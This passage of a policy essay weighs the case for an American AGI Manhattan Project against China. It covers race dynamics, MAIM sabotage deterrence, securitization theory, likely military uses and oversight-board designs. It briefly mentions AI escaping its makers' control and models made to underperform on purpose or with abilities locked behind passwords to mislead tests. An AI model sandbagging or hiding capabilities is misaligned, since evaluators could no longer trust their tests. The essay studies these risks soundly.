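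Analysts interpret this evidence differently. VandeHei, in *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026), describes a government preoccupied with adoption and state control. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities to constraints on the industry as well as to policy. If that is right, some developers might pursue frontier AI harder if they could. Choyleva, in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026), argues that China can pursue frontier AI and wide deployment at the same time. Thompson, in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), recalls that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming and would change everything. That now seems less true of the companies, but the evidence about the state has changed much less.

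Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on China already racing. In Situational Awareness, he wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI" and argued that the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort. He compared China to Google, which looked far behind when ChatGPT came out but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. He thought China could catch up by building more power stations and stealing American algorithms. He estimated that Chinese-made chips gave perhaps a half to a third of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, and that a determined state could afford the extra cost.

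It is reasonable to plan for this possibility, but planners should consider whether their own side's actions make it more likely. Helberg did not address that question when he claimed that China was already racing.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is the best-known attempt to argue against the superiority rationale from its own assumptions. It grants that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, anyone who races has to get past three dangers.

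The first is war. If an American superintelligence could cancel out China's nuclear deterrent, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished. They might use hacking or conventional weapons in a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, gambling that the United States would not answer with a nuclear strike. Good security would give China more reason to attack, because it could not keep pace by stealing the work.

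Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would lose its main reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, which would be difficult given the electricity, chips and people involved. Or Chinese leaders might think they could still win, which implies a race too close for anyone to spare time for safety.

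The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is in general, but they argue that it is worse and more likely if the decisive-advantage assumption is true. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten its owner if it escaped control. To be decisive, it would have to improve too fast for rivals to keep up, which would leave its developers little time to adapt their methods of control.

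The third is damage to democracy at home. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, and a coup would become much easier. A race would make this worse because it rewards secrecy and haste.

The argument about war is the strongest of the three because it relies only on premises the advocates already accept. Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and a strong temptation to disable an enemy's computing clusters. The argument about democracy depends more on how the project is designed. Aschenbrenner would answer that a government chain of command with Senate-confirmed officials is safer than a private company, though neither arrangement would guarantee that those in charge obey the law.

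Much of this argument doesn't apply to someone who expects AGI to bring a useful but not decisive military lead. China would then have less reason to risk a war, and the United States less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Their argument is therefore stronger against Aschenbrenner than against the US-China commission, which never explained how much of an advantage it expected.

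### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

An advocate could accept all these dangers and still think a race unavoidable if they see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both sides then race, even though both would prefer that neither did. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is instead a trust dilemma, in which a state wants to hold back if its rival does, and races only if it expects the rival to race.

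The table shows how one state might value each outcome, with higher numbers for better ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma figures to illustrate the pro-racing view, and the last column gives their own final estimate.

| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma: Katzke and Futerman | Trust dilemma: Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 | 5 |
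| It races alone | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state does better by matching its rival. If the rival holds back, it gets 10 for holding back and 2 for racing. If the rival races, it gets 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects the other to do.

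The state therefore needs some confidence that its rival will hold back too, but how much depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is more than one in nine. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's, the threshold is one in three. Both sets of numbers are illustrative, so these thresholds are not estimates, but they do show why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work even if they are far from perfect.

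One of their own examples supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence. If they hold back, they see a 20% chance that China will build it, which they regard as equally disastrous. They will build, even though they are 80% confident of Chinese restraint, and would hold back only if that confidence rose above 90%. But if building also carried a separate 15% risk of an equally disastrous war, its total risk would be about 24%, and holding back would be the better choice.

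A rational government could therefore still prefer to race if it was optimistic about control and thought war unlikely. It might also tolerate more risk than Katzke and Futerman would like. Some Americans in the Cold War said "better dead than Red", and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials in an AI race would likewise accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind. The trust dilemma describes governments that take the dangers seriously, and nobody has shown that the American and Chinese governments both do.

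In this model, mutual restraint also requires the American and Chinese governments to restrain their companies. If the US government founded no national project but let American companies build superintelligence, China would face much the same threat.

Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement could be verified more easily than most limits on military AI. They argue that arms control usually fails when inspectors cannot tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, or when inspections would reveal too many other secrets. A superintelligence project would need the very largest data centres, which can be spotted by satellite. But satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, and a company could use the same data centre to serve customers and to train a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into the chips.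 They concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear a race but trust treaties less. They expect each power to sabotage any project that looks likely to escape its makers' control or give a rival control of the world. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

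A state would begin with espionage. It could then secretly tamper with a rival's training runs to make the finished model perform badly, and later openly hack cooling systems or power plants. Missile strikes on data centres would be close to the last resort. Data centres would be hard to protect because those above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still damage it.

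Hendrycks and his co-authors think a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a bad way to gain superiority. Satellites would easily find a huge computing site in the desert, and many of the best researchers would be Chinese nationals. To succeed, the United States would have to avoid sabotage, outpace China, keep control of self-improving AI, and turn the result into a weapon that China could not counter. They think the typical outcome would be extreme escalation. They oppose a bid for dominance but still want the United States to compete militarily, including by making its own chips and drones.

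The Harrises of Gladstone AI also proposed sabotaging Chinese projects, but to keep the United States ahead. In a MAIM standoff, the United States would have to accept that China could sabotage American projects too. To keep the standoff stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend that governments explain in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, put large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

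Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might buy time, but they have several doubts:

- Attacks on big data centres would not stop progress in algorithms and chips. In time, developers might need much less computing power to reach the same level, so sabotage could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good.
- Well-defended projects might become very hard to hack, especially if AI finds and fixes their weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong data centre and start a nuclear crisis.
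- Deterrence works only if each government knows that the other will attack, and why. A leader who did not believe in superintelligence might see no reason to expect an attack.
- States that train AI to prevail over a powerful enemy may make it more likely to seek power for itself.

The second doubt is the most serious because it undermines the claim that MAIM is stable. A way into a computer network can disappear with the next software update, which makes it a less durable basis for deterrence than nuclear weapons that will keep working for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject MAIM outright, because a race would also risk nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater.

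The Harrises pointed out that private labs also face the threat of sabotage. A national project would differ mainly because it would be a clearer target and would show that the American government wanted the result for itself.

### Would an American race create a Chinese one?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own case against racing is mostly that it would undermine safety. Many safety tests are meant to show when developers should stop, so they are of little use to a developer who will not stop. If a race doubled the pace of development, safety researchers would also have only half as long to study each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaced it. Some protections, such as new laws or an agreement with China, take time to put in place however good the technology is.

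They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race no matter what. They think that case is unrealistic because American racing would persuade China to join. Acting on the superiority rationale could therefore make its second step true.

American officials have talked about beating China at AI for years, and a congressional commission publicly recommended a race to AGI in 2024. Chinese state plans in 2026 still focused on adoption, so talk alone does not seem to have led the Chinese state to race. But a funded American project would be a much stronger signal, and there is no comparable case for judging how China would respond.

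Their argument is weaker on the alternative to a race. Their last step in turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma is to raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because they argue that cooperation would bring further benefits. But they leave open how likely the necessary cooperation is, which is where advocates of a race disagree with them most.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a healthy lead

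Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that if both governments understood AGI's power well enough to take its dangers seriously, each would also see that being a few months behind could mean staying behind for good. He also thinks "breakout" would be far too easy, meaning that either side could break the treaty, start an intelligence explosion and win before the other caught up.

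He contrasts this with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up many warheads but kept thousands, so either side would have gained little by secretly building some more. An agreement to keep none would have been fragile, because the first country to build a few would have had a huge advantage. He thinks a ban on superintelligence would be fragile for the same reason, and that rapid technological change would make it even more so.

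He sees hope only if the democracies are well ahead. With a two-year lead, they could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that their systems were safe, or use much of their computing power for safety research. With a two-month lead, they would have no such margin and would keep going for fear of China. The United States would wait until it was sure to win before offering China shared benefits and non-interference in return for accepting American rules.

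The breakout argument is good, and Katzke and Futerman do not fully answer it. If a country had to build new data centres before it could cheat, others would have months or years to notice. But a country that already had enough computing power for its ordinary industries could switch some of it to a forbidden training run very quickly. A treaty would then depend on inspectors detecting the switch before the country gained a decisive advantage. Nobody knows how long detecting the switch or gaining that advantage would take. A slower intelligence explosion would help the inspectors and make a short lead less valuable.

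Aschenbrenner's alternative has a similar problem with timing. China has the most reason to attack when an American victory becomes clear. He intends his offer to prevent this, but China would have to trust a promise from a country that was about to become strong enough to break it. If the two governments could trust each other that much, a treaty before the race would also look less fanciful.

The existing lead is also small by his standard. Public Chinese models were months behind American ones in late 2026, so a six-month pause might erase the lead unless unreleased American models are much further ahead. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* doubts that either country will build and keep a lead large enough to impose its values on the world for long.

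A national project could widen the gap with China by pooling American computing power, which is probably the best argument for one on these grounds. But Anthropic, in its case for democratic leadership, sets out two scenarios for 2028 and argues that the main task is to avoid helping China catch up, particularly through access to American computing power. Export controls and better-guarded labs would serve that purpose without a national project. Even if a project produced a two-year lead, it would not have to use any of that time for safety, and the officials in charge would be under pressure to use it to get further ahead.

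## What happens when AI is declared a matter of national survival?

Aschenbrenner argues that the survival of free countries may depend on who builds AGI first. Political scientists have studied such arguments since the 1990s and call the process securitization. A speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival, an audience agrees, and the government can then do things that people would normally resist. The case for an AGI Manhattan Project has completed only part of this process. Many American politicians repeat the warning about China, but Congress has not founded the project.

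### How securitization works

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Other scholars at the time wanted to treat poverty, human rights and the environment as security issues. According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), Buzan and Wæver's group, the Copenhagen School, was wary of this because it thought that calling something a security issue put the state at the centre and could lead to extreme responses outside the normal limits of law and politics.

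Their account has five elements:

- The speaker, or "securitizing actor", declares that something is in mortal danger. This is usually an official or another powerful person, whose warnings carry weight.
- The "referent object" is the thing in danger. It is often the state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or the climate.
- The existential threat is whatever might destroy it.
- The audience consists of the people the speaker has to convince, such as voters, legislators or generals.
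- The extraordinary measures are steps that normal rules would not allow, such as suspending civil rights.

How people respond to a danger does not depend only on its size. Far more people die in traffic accidents each year than in terrorist attacks, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify wars and mass surveillance, while handling road deaths through ordinary politics.

In a passage quoted in E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory*, Buzan and his co-authors compared declaring an issue a matter of survival to placing a bet or naming a ship, because the words perform an act as well as describe something. They called the declaration alone a "securitizing move", meaning an attempt to securitize the issue. The attempt succeeds "only if and when the audience accepts it as such". This standard is fairly easy to meet, since the claim needs only enough "resonance" to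 make emergency measures possible, even if nobody adopts them.

Desecuritization, the reverse process, returns an issue to ordinary politics, where people can again debate it and weigh it against other goals. The Copenhagen School generally prefers this. Governments can still regulate the danger. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that drug companies and aircraft makers face similar requirements without anyone declaring an emergency.

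### Two sentences about AGI

The US-China commission urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner wrote that in this race "the free world's very survival will be at stake". The table breaks each sentence into the five elements and adds material from the rest of the text.

| Element | Commission, November 2024 | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
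| Speaker | Advisers whom Congress appoints | A former OpenAI researcher who was starting an AGI fund |
| Thing in danger | Absent; "economic and military leadership" elsewhere | The free world |
| Threat | Only a hint, in "racing"; China elsewhere | Losing the race; China elsewhere |
| Audience | Congress | Anyone who read the essay, including officials |
| Extraordinary measure | A programme like the Manhattan Project | Absent; The Project elsewhere |

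Aschenbrenner's sentence is a textbook claim of existential threat. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read his whole essay as making the same kind of claim, in which the United States is under threat as the representative of the free world.

The commission's sentence fits less well, because the commissioners asked for a wartime measure without claiming a mortal danger. The words "Manhattan Project" suggest a wartime emergency, but even the chapter behind the sentence describes only a threat to American leadership. A country can lose its lead and survive, as Britain did in the twentieth century.

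### Did the audience accept the claim?

A speaker may face several audiences at once. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *'Securitization' revisited*, recommend looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose consent allows the government to act. They also distinguish moral support from a formal mandate. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public, but winning the vote in Parliament was enough for his government to act.

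The enabling audience for an AGI project is Congress, which would have to fund it. Congress had not established the programme by December 2026, so by this test the commission's recommendation remains an attempt. The test is imperfect because members could believe the warning and still oppose the programme.

Moral support is much easier to find. In a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In June 2026, House Foreign Affairs Committee Chair Brian Mast called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' site.

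Officials have mostly used this language to support policies other than a state project. On the Brookings programme, the China specialist Ryan Hass observed that the administration often cites the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. The belief that China is a mortal threat therefore does not determine which policy to adopt, since Aschenbrenner concluded from the same rivalry that the government should take charge of AI, while the administration decided it should mostly stay out of the way.

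Companies can use the argument too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Amazon telling the government that "economic and national security interests" are best served by policies that favour "open markets". The paper argues that such framing turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival. Cutting regulations is ordinary politics and breaks no rules, but it starts to resemble securitization when officials use the threat to end debate over which regulations are worth keeping.

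Trump and Xi took a small step in the other direction in May 2026. At a meeting in Beijing, they agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). Regular talks would move part of the rivalry into ordinary diplomacy. But Mast made his "supervillain" remark a month later, so the agreement did not end such language.

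### What studies of official language have found

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and The New York Times. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each appeared. They found two ways of treating AI as a security issue: naming an enemy and calling for urgent, exceptional action, or describing risks that a government can manage with precautions and safety margins.

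Whether a document emphasized militarization or regulation seemed to depend on who wrote it. In a report by the NSCAI, the earlier national security commission on AI, "militarization" made up 10.67% of the coded passages and "regulation" 3.34%. In Biden's order the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. The NSCAI report also mentioned China 696 times. A commission with a defence mandate will naturally write more about defence, but the contrast does suggest that a government's choice of whom to ask partly determines the answer it gets. Party politics may also explain some of the difference, since most of the enemy-centred documents came from Trump's first term. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had too few texts to separate the two explanations.

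Most of the scientists' statements in their sample described a danger to humanity as a whole. The best known is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike most of the technical authors, Aschenbrenner focused on one group of countries.

In China, the security concern is often domestic order. In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official statements and argued that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. He warned that this could backfire by turning the industry inward and damaging China's hopes of leading in AI. According to Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, ChatGPT then raised fears that China was losing ground to the United States and that the technology would spread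 ideas dangerous to the regime. The government responded by tightening regulation of generative AI, while American officials were citing security fears to argue for looser regulation.

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, found a similar contrast. They used a computer to map which terms tended to appear within about fifteen words of each other in official AI policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, "safety" was most closely associated with "robustness" and "reliability", as in engineering. In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was most closely associated with "stability". The military hardly features in these results, partly because the study covered regulatory and strategic documents, including Biden's order, which Trump has since revoked. Defence planning documents might look quite different.

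In *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (2025), Schmid, Diehl and Reuter summarise their study of whether governments really see an AI arms race, which covered 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union. The papers occasionally mentioned weapons, including "killer bees" in one Chinese document, but all three powers more often described AI as a key technology for the economy and society. They wanted prosperity and status as well as security, and they wavered between treating AI as a contest with one winner and treating it as something that could benefit everyone. Schmid and colleagues therefore prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race". Most of the official papers they quote date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the study is weak evidence of how governments now think about AGI.

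More recent work is gloomier. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, reconstructed the stories that the same three powers tell about AI in government documents. Their pilot study, *Narratives of "Tech Wars"* (2023), had broken such texts down into setting, protagonists and plot. The new results strengthened their expectation of a growing race between the United States and China, with the European Union closer to a bystander. The paper suggests that a desire for status may be part of the cause.

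None of these studies measures whether such language changes what governments do. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, but they were arguing about risks and did not analyze a corpus of texts. An effect on governments remains plausible, but officials who already intend to race will also talk about racing, so documents alone cannot show whether the language influences their decisions or merely reflects them.

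### The nuclear analogy as a security claim

Buzan and his co-authors thought a securitizing move was more likely to succeed if people already associated the subject with danger. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons supplies that association by bringing to mind a weapon that can destroy a country, a rival close behind, and a secret government project that succeeded.

The nuclear comparison can also support the opposite policy. Gibbons notes that people who want international controls on AI draw on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Advocates of a race think of the Manhattan Project instead. Both groups can use the analogy to argue that AI is an emergency, but it gives no reason to prefer either response.

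Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power but objects that the harm happens differently. A president who orders a nuclear launch could kill millions of people within half an hour. An executive who releases an AI model to the public, a step with no nuclear equivalent, harms nobody directly but lets many other people use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud.

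A government can keep a bomb safe by guarding it, but with AI it must also decide who may use a model and for what. Guards and secret cities help prevent the theft of a model but do little to stop legitimate customers from misusing it. Gibbons wants policymakers to create time and space to deal with these dangers, whereas a crash programme is meant to speed up development. In China-US Focus in December 2025, Li Yan, of a Beijing research institute, attributed the Manhattan Project's success to the particular conditions of its time.

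Some authors think the comparison understates the danger. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press), borrows Aschenbrenner's image of moving from atomic to hydrogen bombs and calls on military leaders to treat AGI as "an existential contest for the future of human civilization". His opening scenario contains every element of securitization. The Supreme Court allows the government to seize AI companies because of "existential weapon-like threats", and officials take over OpenAI under emergency powers in 2027. Three years later the American and Chinese systems destroy each other, along with nearly all advanced technology. The scenario is fiction and is not evidence about AGI, but it fits poorly with a case for racing, because the emergency measures work and the country is still ruined.

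### What the theory leaves out

Buzan and his co-authors wanted to explain how people come to agree that something is dangerous, so their theory cannot show whether a threat is real. A true warning can succeed or fail in the same way as a false one. Showing that Aschenbrenner made a securitizing move therefore doesn't count against his argument. It takes separate evidence, about weapons and about China, to judge whether AGI would be decisive and whether China is racing to build it.

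The theory is also vague about what counts as success. Stritzel (2007) found several internal tensions in it, and Wæver has conceded that the idea of an audience needs a better definition. He also treated whatever elites call a security problem as one by definition, in a line quoted in *'Securitization' revisited*. By that definition, AGI is already a security problem, whatever Congress does. The version that requires an audience is more useful here because it allows for securitization to fail.

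A third weakness, and the most important for anyone watching a real programme, is the focus on speeches. Balzacq and his co-authors describe how scholars have turned to routine practice, such as databases, budgets, procedures and the habits of security professionals. One study they discuss found that governments had used quite ordinary laws to set up waiting zones inside airports, where they hold migrants. Much of what the US-China commission wanted for AI would likewise have relied on existing tools, such as multiyear contracts and the priority rating for defence orders. The Pentagon already buys AI under ordinary contracts, so a shift towards military work could happen through many small purchases, without a speech or a vote.

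Securitization can also be the right response. Some critics of the Copenhagen School think climate change is serious enough to justify it. The political scientist Rita Floyd has proposed tests adapted from the ethics of war: the threat must be real, the thing in danger must be worth protecting, and the response must fit the threat. The theft of AI models by foreign spies plausibly passes the first two tests, and better security at the labs would pass the third. A crash programme to build AGI is harder to justify as a response to theft, since it would create more for spies to steal.

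Measures that protect one country can also protect others. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of American rules that make labs guard their models against China, which would also keep the models from terrorists. They add that states first gave up biological weapons for reasons of national security and only later negotiated a treaty. They conclude that much depends on whether a government is more worried about threats it shares with its rivals, such as AI-designed pathogens or loss of control of AI, or about losing to a rival.

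### Secrecy, oversight and the choice of agency

If Congress accepted that AGI was a matter of national survival, the theory's safest prediction is that the resulting project would be secret, because people who believe a rival could destroy them will not want to publish what they are building. Oversight would probably weaken too, since officials who win acceptance for an emergency gain freedom from rules that would otherwise bind them, and legislators find it hard to question work they cannot see. Aschenbrenner's proposal for Senate-confirmed leaders would help with this, but confirmation would not show senators what those leaders did once in office.

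The prediction about the lead agency is less certain. Balzacq and his co-authors report that security professionals gain influence by persuading others that they understand the danger best. If the stated danger is military defeat, the Pentagon and the spy agencies have the strongest claim to understand it. The commission named only the defence secretary, and SCSP wanted a general in command of its proposed computing cluster. The Harrises of Gladstone AI preferred the Department of Energy, which is only a partial exception because it also runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

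Apollo is the best counterexample. It grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union and had the same top priority rating that the commission wanted for AI, but a civilian agency ran it and the moon landing was shown on live television. One explanation is that Apollo was mainly meant to win prestige, so it had to be public. A national AGI project might be similarly open if it were also founded for prestige, but one founded on fear of defeat would have good reason to hide its best results.

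## Would weapons and intelligence uses be the default deliverables?

If a government founds an AGI project to gain military superiority, weapons and intelligence uses are its intended deliverables. Drift towards weapons can only happen in a project with a broader stated purpose, such as science or economic growth. Critics of a superiority project therefore have to argue against the purpose itself. Supporters of a broader project need rules to protect its purpose and figures that show where the money goes.

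The clearest case of weapons as the mission is the Special Competitive Studies Project's 2025 memo *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, which asked for several AGI programmes "for national security purposes". It also calls AGI the next general-purpose technology that will drive economies, so believing that AGI has many uses evidently doesn't lead people to propose a programme with equally broad aims. The US-China commission's recommendation, by contrast, named no uses for AGI, so the programme it proposed could have served almost any purpose.

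A project could also start with broad aims and narrow them later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a partnership between companies and the state that begins by trying to keep America's lead in AI. The government then takes full control of it to seek a decisive advantage. The staff, data centres and models might stay the same, which would make the change in aims easy to miss.

### Pressures towards military work

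If the armed forces were paying, they would ask for what they need. CSIS's article on a second Manhattan Project, which a serving Army general co-wrote, suggests they might ask for AI agents that help with artillery and missile fire, supply, protection and planning, and for AI built into "doctrine, training, and combat power". The article also proposes that the Army train people for the civilian AI economy, so its list is not purely military. This pressure would decide the outcome only if the armed forces paid for much of the work. The Harrises expected private investors to fund the models while the government paid for security, control research and oversight, which would give the government less say over the models' design than if it funded them itself.

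Officials in a race also need a way to measure their lead. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises want intelligence about rivals to guide which capabilities the project develops. The operators they interviewed said that nobody knows whether a capability is real until someone has used it against an adversary. Managers who measured progress that way would build tools to use against Chinese networks and laboratories. But officials could also measure their lead by chip production, computing power and the quality of each country's models, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team discusses. To lead on those measures, they would build a bigger general model. The team warns that model tests can mislead, because a rival can make its model underperform on purpose or lock its best abilities behind a password. That would give officials a reason to trust operations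 more than tests.

Secrecy may be the strongest pressure toward weapons and intelligence uses, because it works even if nobody in charge prefers them. If people need a security clearance to use the best model, its users will mostly be soldiers, spies, weapons scientists and their contractors, and they will use it for their own work. A hospital can't ask for improvements to a system it doesn't know about. This assumes that the government classifies the model itself. A company can keep a model's weights secret and still let the public use it over the internet, so protecting AGI from theft doesn't require keeping civilians out. But officials would have another reason to keep them out if the model were also very good at hacking, as a model able to automate AI research probably would be.

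Military and civilian uses would also compete for computing power. A chip can't search satellite images and do medical research at the same time, so if chips were scarce and defence came first, civilians would get what was left. The commission's proposed priority rating would not determine who gets computing time, since it covers only the supply of parts. Civilian researchers would be most affected if the government used the Defense Production Act to buy most of the available computing power, because they would then have few alternatives. According to Dubach, as of May 2026 the government had not invoked the act for the kind of project Aschenbrenner proposed.

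If Congress's defence committees renewed the project's budget every year, its managers would need results that mattered to those committees. Giving the project to the Department of Energy would only partly avoid this problem, because the annual defence authorisation act also covers that department's nuclear weapons work. The Harrises recommend "no-year" funding, which an agency can still spend after the fiscal year ends, so that budget deadlocks don't freeze the project. Such funding would weaken the committees' influence, but it would also remove a regular occasion for legislators to ask what the project was making.

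These five reasons are not independent. A government that gave the project to the Pentagon would get a military customer, military secrecy and military committees all at once. If it chose a civilian agency and open results, it might avoid most of them.

### The case for civilian products

Aschenbrenner's timetable suggests that the project's first product would be a research tool. In *Situational Awareness*, the project's leaders have to manage "a hundred million AGIs furiously automating AI research", and new weapons come out of what those systems achieve. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* argues that autonomous drones and better target recognition probably won't depend on very large general models. The armed forces might therefore look outside the project for these, and a small specialised system may serve them better if they want improved drones next year.

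This is a good argument that a research tool would come first, but it is little help in predicting what would follow. People can give a general model a new task by changing its instructions, so the first military use might come within days. Tasks such as breaking into networks, reading intercepted messages and planning operations need no new hardware, so intelligence uses look more likely than weapons to arrive early.

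Forethought, a research group, expects people to use AGI mainly for commerce, not for military or scientific purposes. That is plausible for the world as a whole, but a single government project could use it very differently. Most computers are used for civilian purposes, yet the US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. Its first big job, in 1945, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

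Another reply is that defence would come first, as Aschenbrenner proposes. How much this would restrain a project depends on the kind of defence. An AI looking for flaws in a widely used operating system, for example, reads the code, guesses where an error might be, and writes an attack to test the guess. Attackers and defenders do the same work up to this point. The defender then reports the flaw to the software's maker, who patches it, while the attacker keeps it secret and uses it.

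Patching a software flaw also protects Chinese computers that run the same software. This is an added benefit if a programme is meant to make everyone safer, but if it seeks superiority, it loses a way into its rival's networks. American agencies already have to choose between disclosing flaws and keeping them secret for their own use, and they have had a published procedure for doing so since 2017. With AI, they could face far more of these decisions.

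Other defensive work is easier to tell apart from attack. A vaccine stockpile can't hurt anyone, although IFP's *Preparing for Launch* notes that AI able to speed up medical research could also help people engineer biological weapons, and that defences may not improve as fast as attacks. Missile interceptors are more ambiguous, because a country with a near-perfect shield could strike first with little fear of retaliation, which would upset the balance of power that Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve. "Defence first" would restrain a superiority project only if its managers gave away patches and other protections that also helped the rival.

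Economic strength is part of military strength, so a project that ignored medicine, energy and ordinary business might be bad strategy. This argument depends on how long officials expect the rivalry to last. Over thirty years, economic growth pays for everything else. But if officials expect AGI to decide the contest within a year or two, they will expect growth to come too late to help. The people most convinced of a decisive advantage usually expect a short contest.

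The companies involved would also want customers. The Harrises would let investors profit from any model that the project's managers knew they could sell securely. That condition would let officials block sales, and they would be most tempted to do so with the newest models. The government might then keep the best system for itself while companies sold older ones to the public. Civilian products could be the project's largest output even though military and intelligence users got everything first.

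Aschenbrenner's precedents show how long civilians may have to wait. The B-47 bomber first flew in 1947, and the Boeing 707 began carrying passengers in 1958. America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station started up in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bomb. A company could release a finished AI model much faster, since it would have no equivalent of an airliner or reactor to design and build. Any long delay would therefore be mostly a political choice.

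For a project founded on military superiority, the case for early use in intelligence and hacking is stronger than the case for early weapons. The case for intelligence and hacking is weakest if companies outside the project keep building and selling models of the same quality.

### Who would decide what the project is for?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralise AGI development, but her paper on how to make such a project safer is the most detailed design for one. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven features: 

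- prompt reports of dangerous capabilities
- procedures for pausing
- a board with legal authority
- separate auditors and risk assessors
- a body to track rivals and plan for crises
- research on verifying treaties
- limits on automated research.

Congress would let the board approve or block both training runs at each new scale and the use of new models for internal research. Before each major step, the technical teams would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the step was safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board because AGI's benefits and dangers extend well beyond the armed forces.

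The board would rule on technical safety and, as far as possible, stay out of decisions about strategic use, so a weapon that reliably did what its operators wanted could pass all its checks. Hastings-Woodhouse worries about giving a few experts too much power, so she leaves decisions about strategic use to the wider policy establishment and the crisis-planning body, which might be an office in the Defense Department.

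She concedes in a footnote that there is no bright line between safety and strategic use. If the project built a model to forecast world events, for example, the board could test how often it made misleading predictions. That test would not show whether China would feel threatened by the model, which also bears on whether using it is wise.

The Interim Committee of 1945, her precedent for a civilian-led board, also shows the limits of civilian control. It advised the president on nuclear energy, which officials already expected to have broad civilian uses, but its first duty was to advise on using the atomic bomb against Japan.

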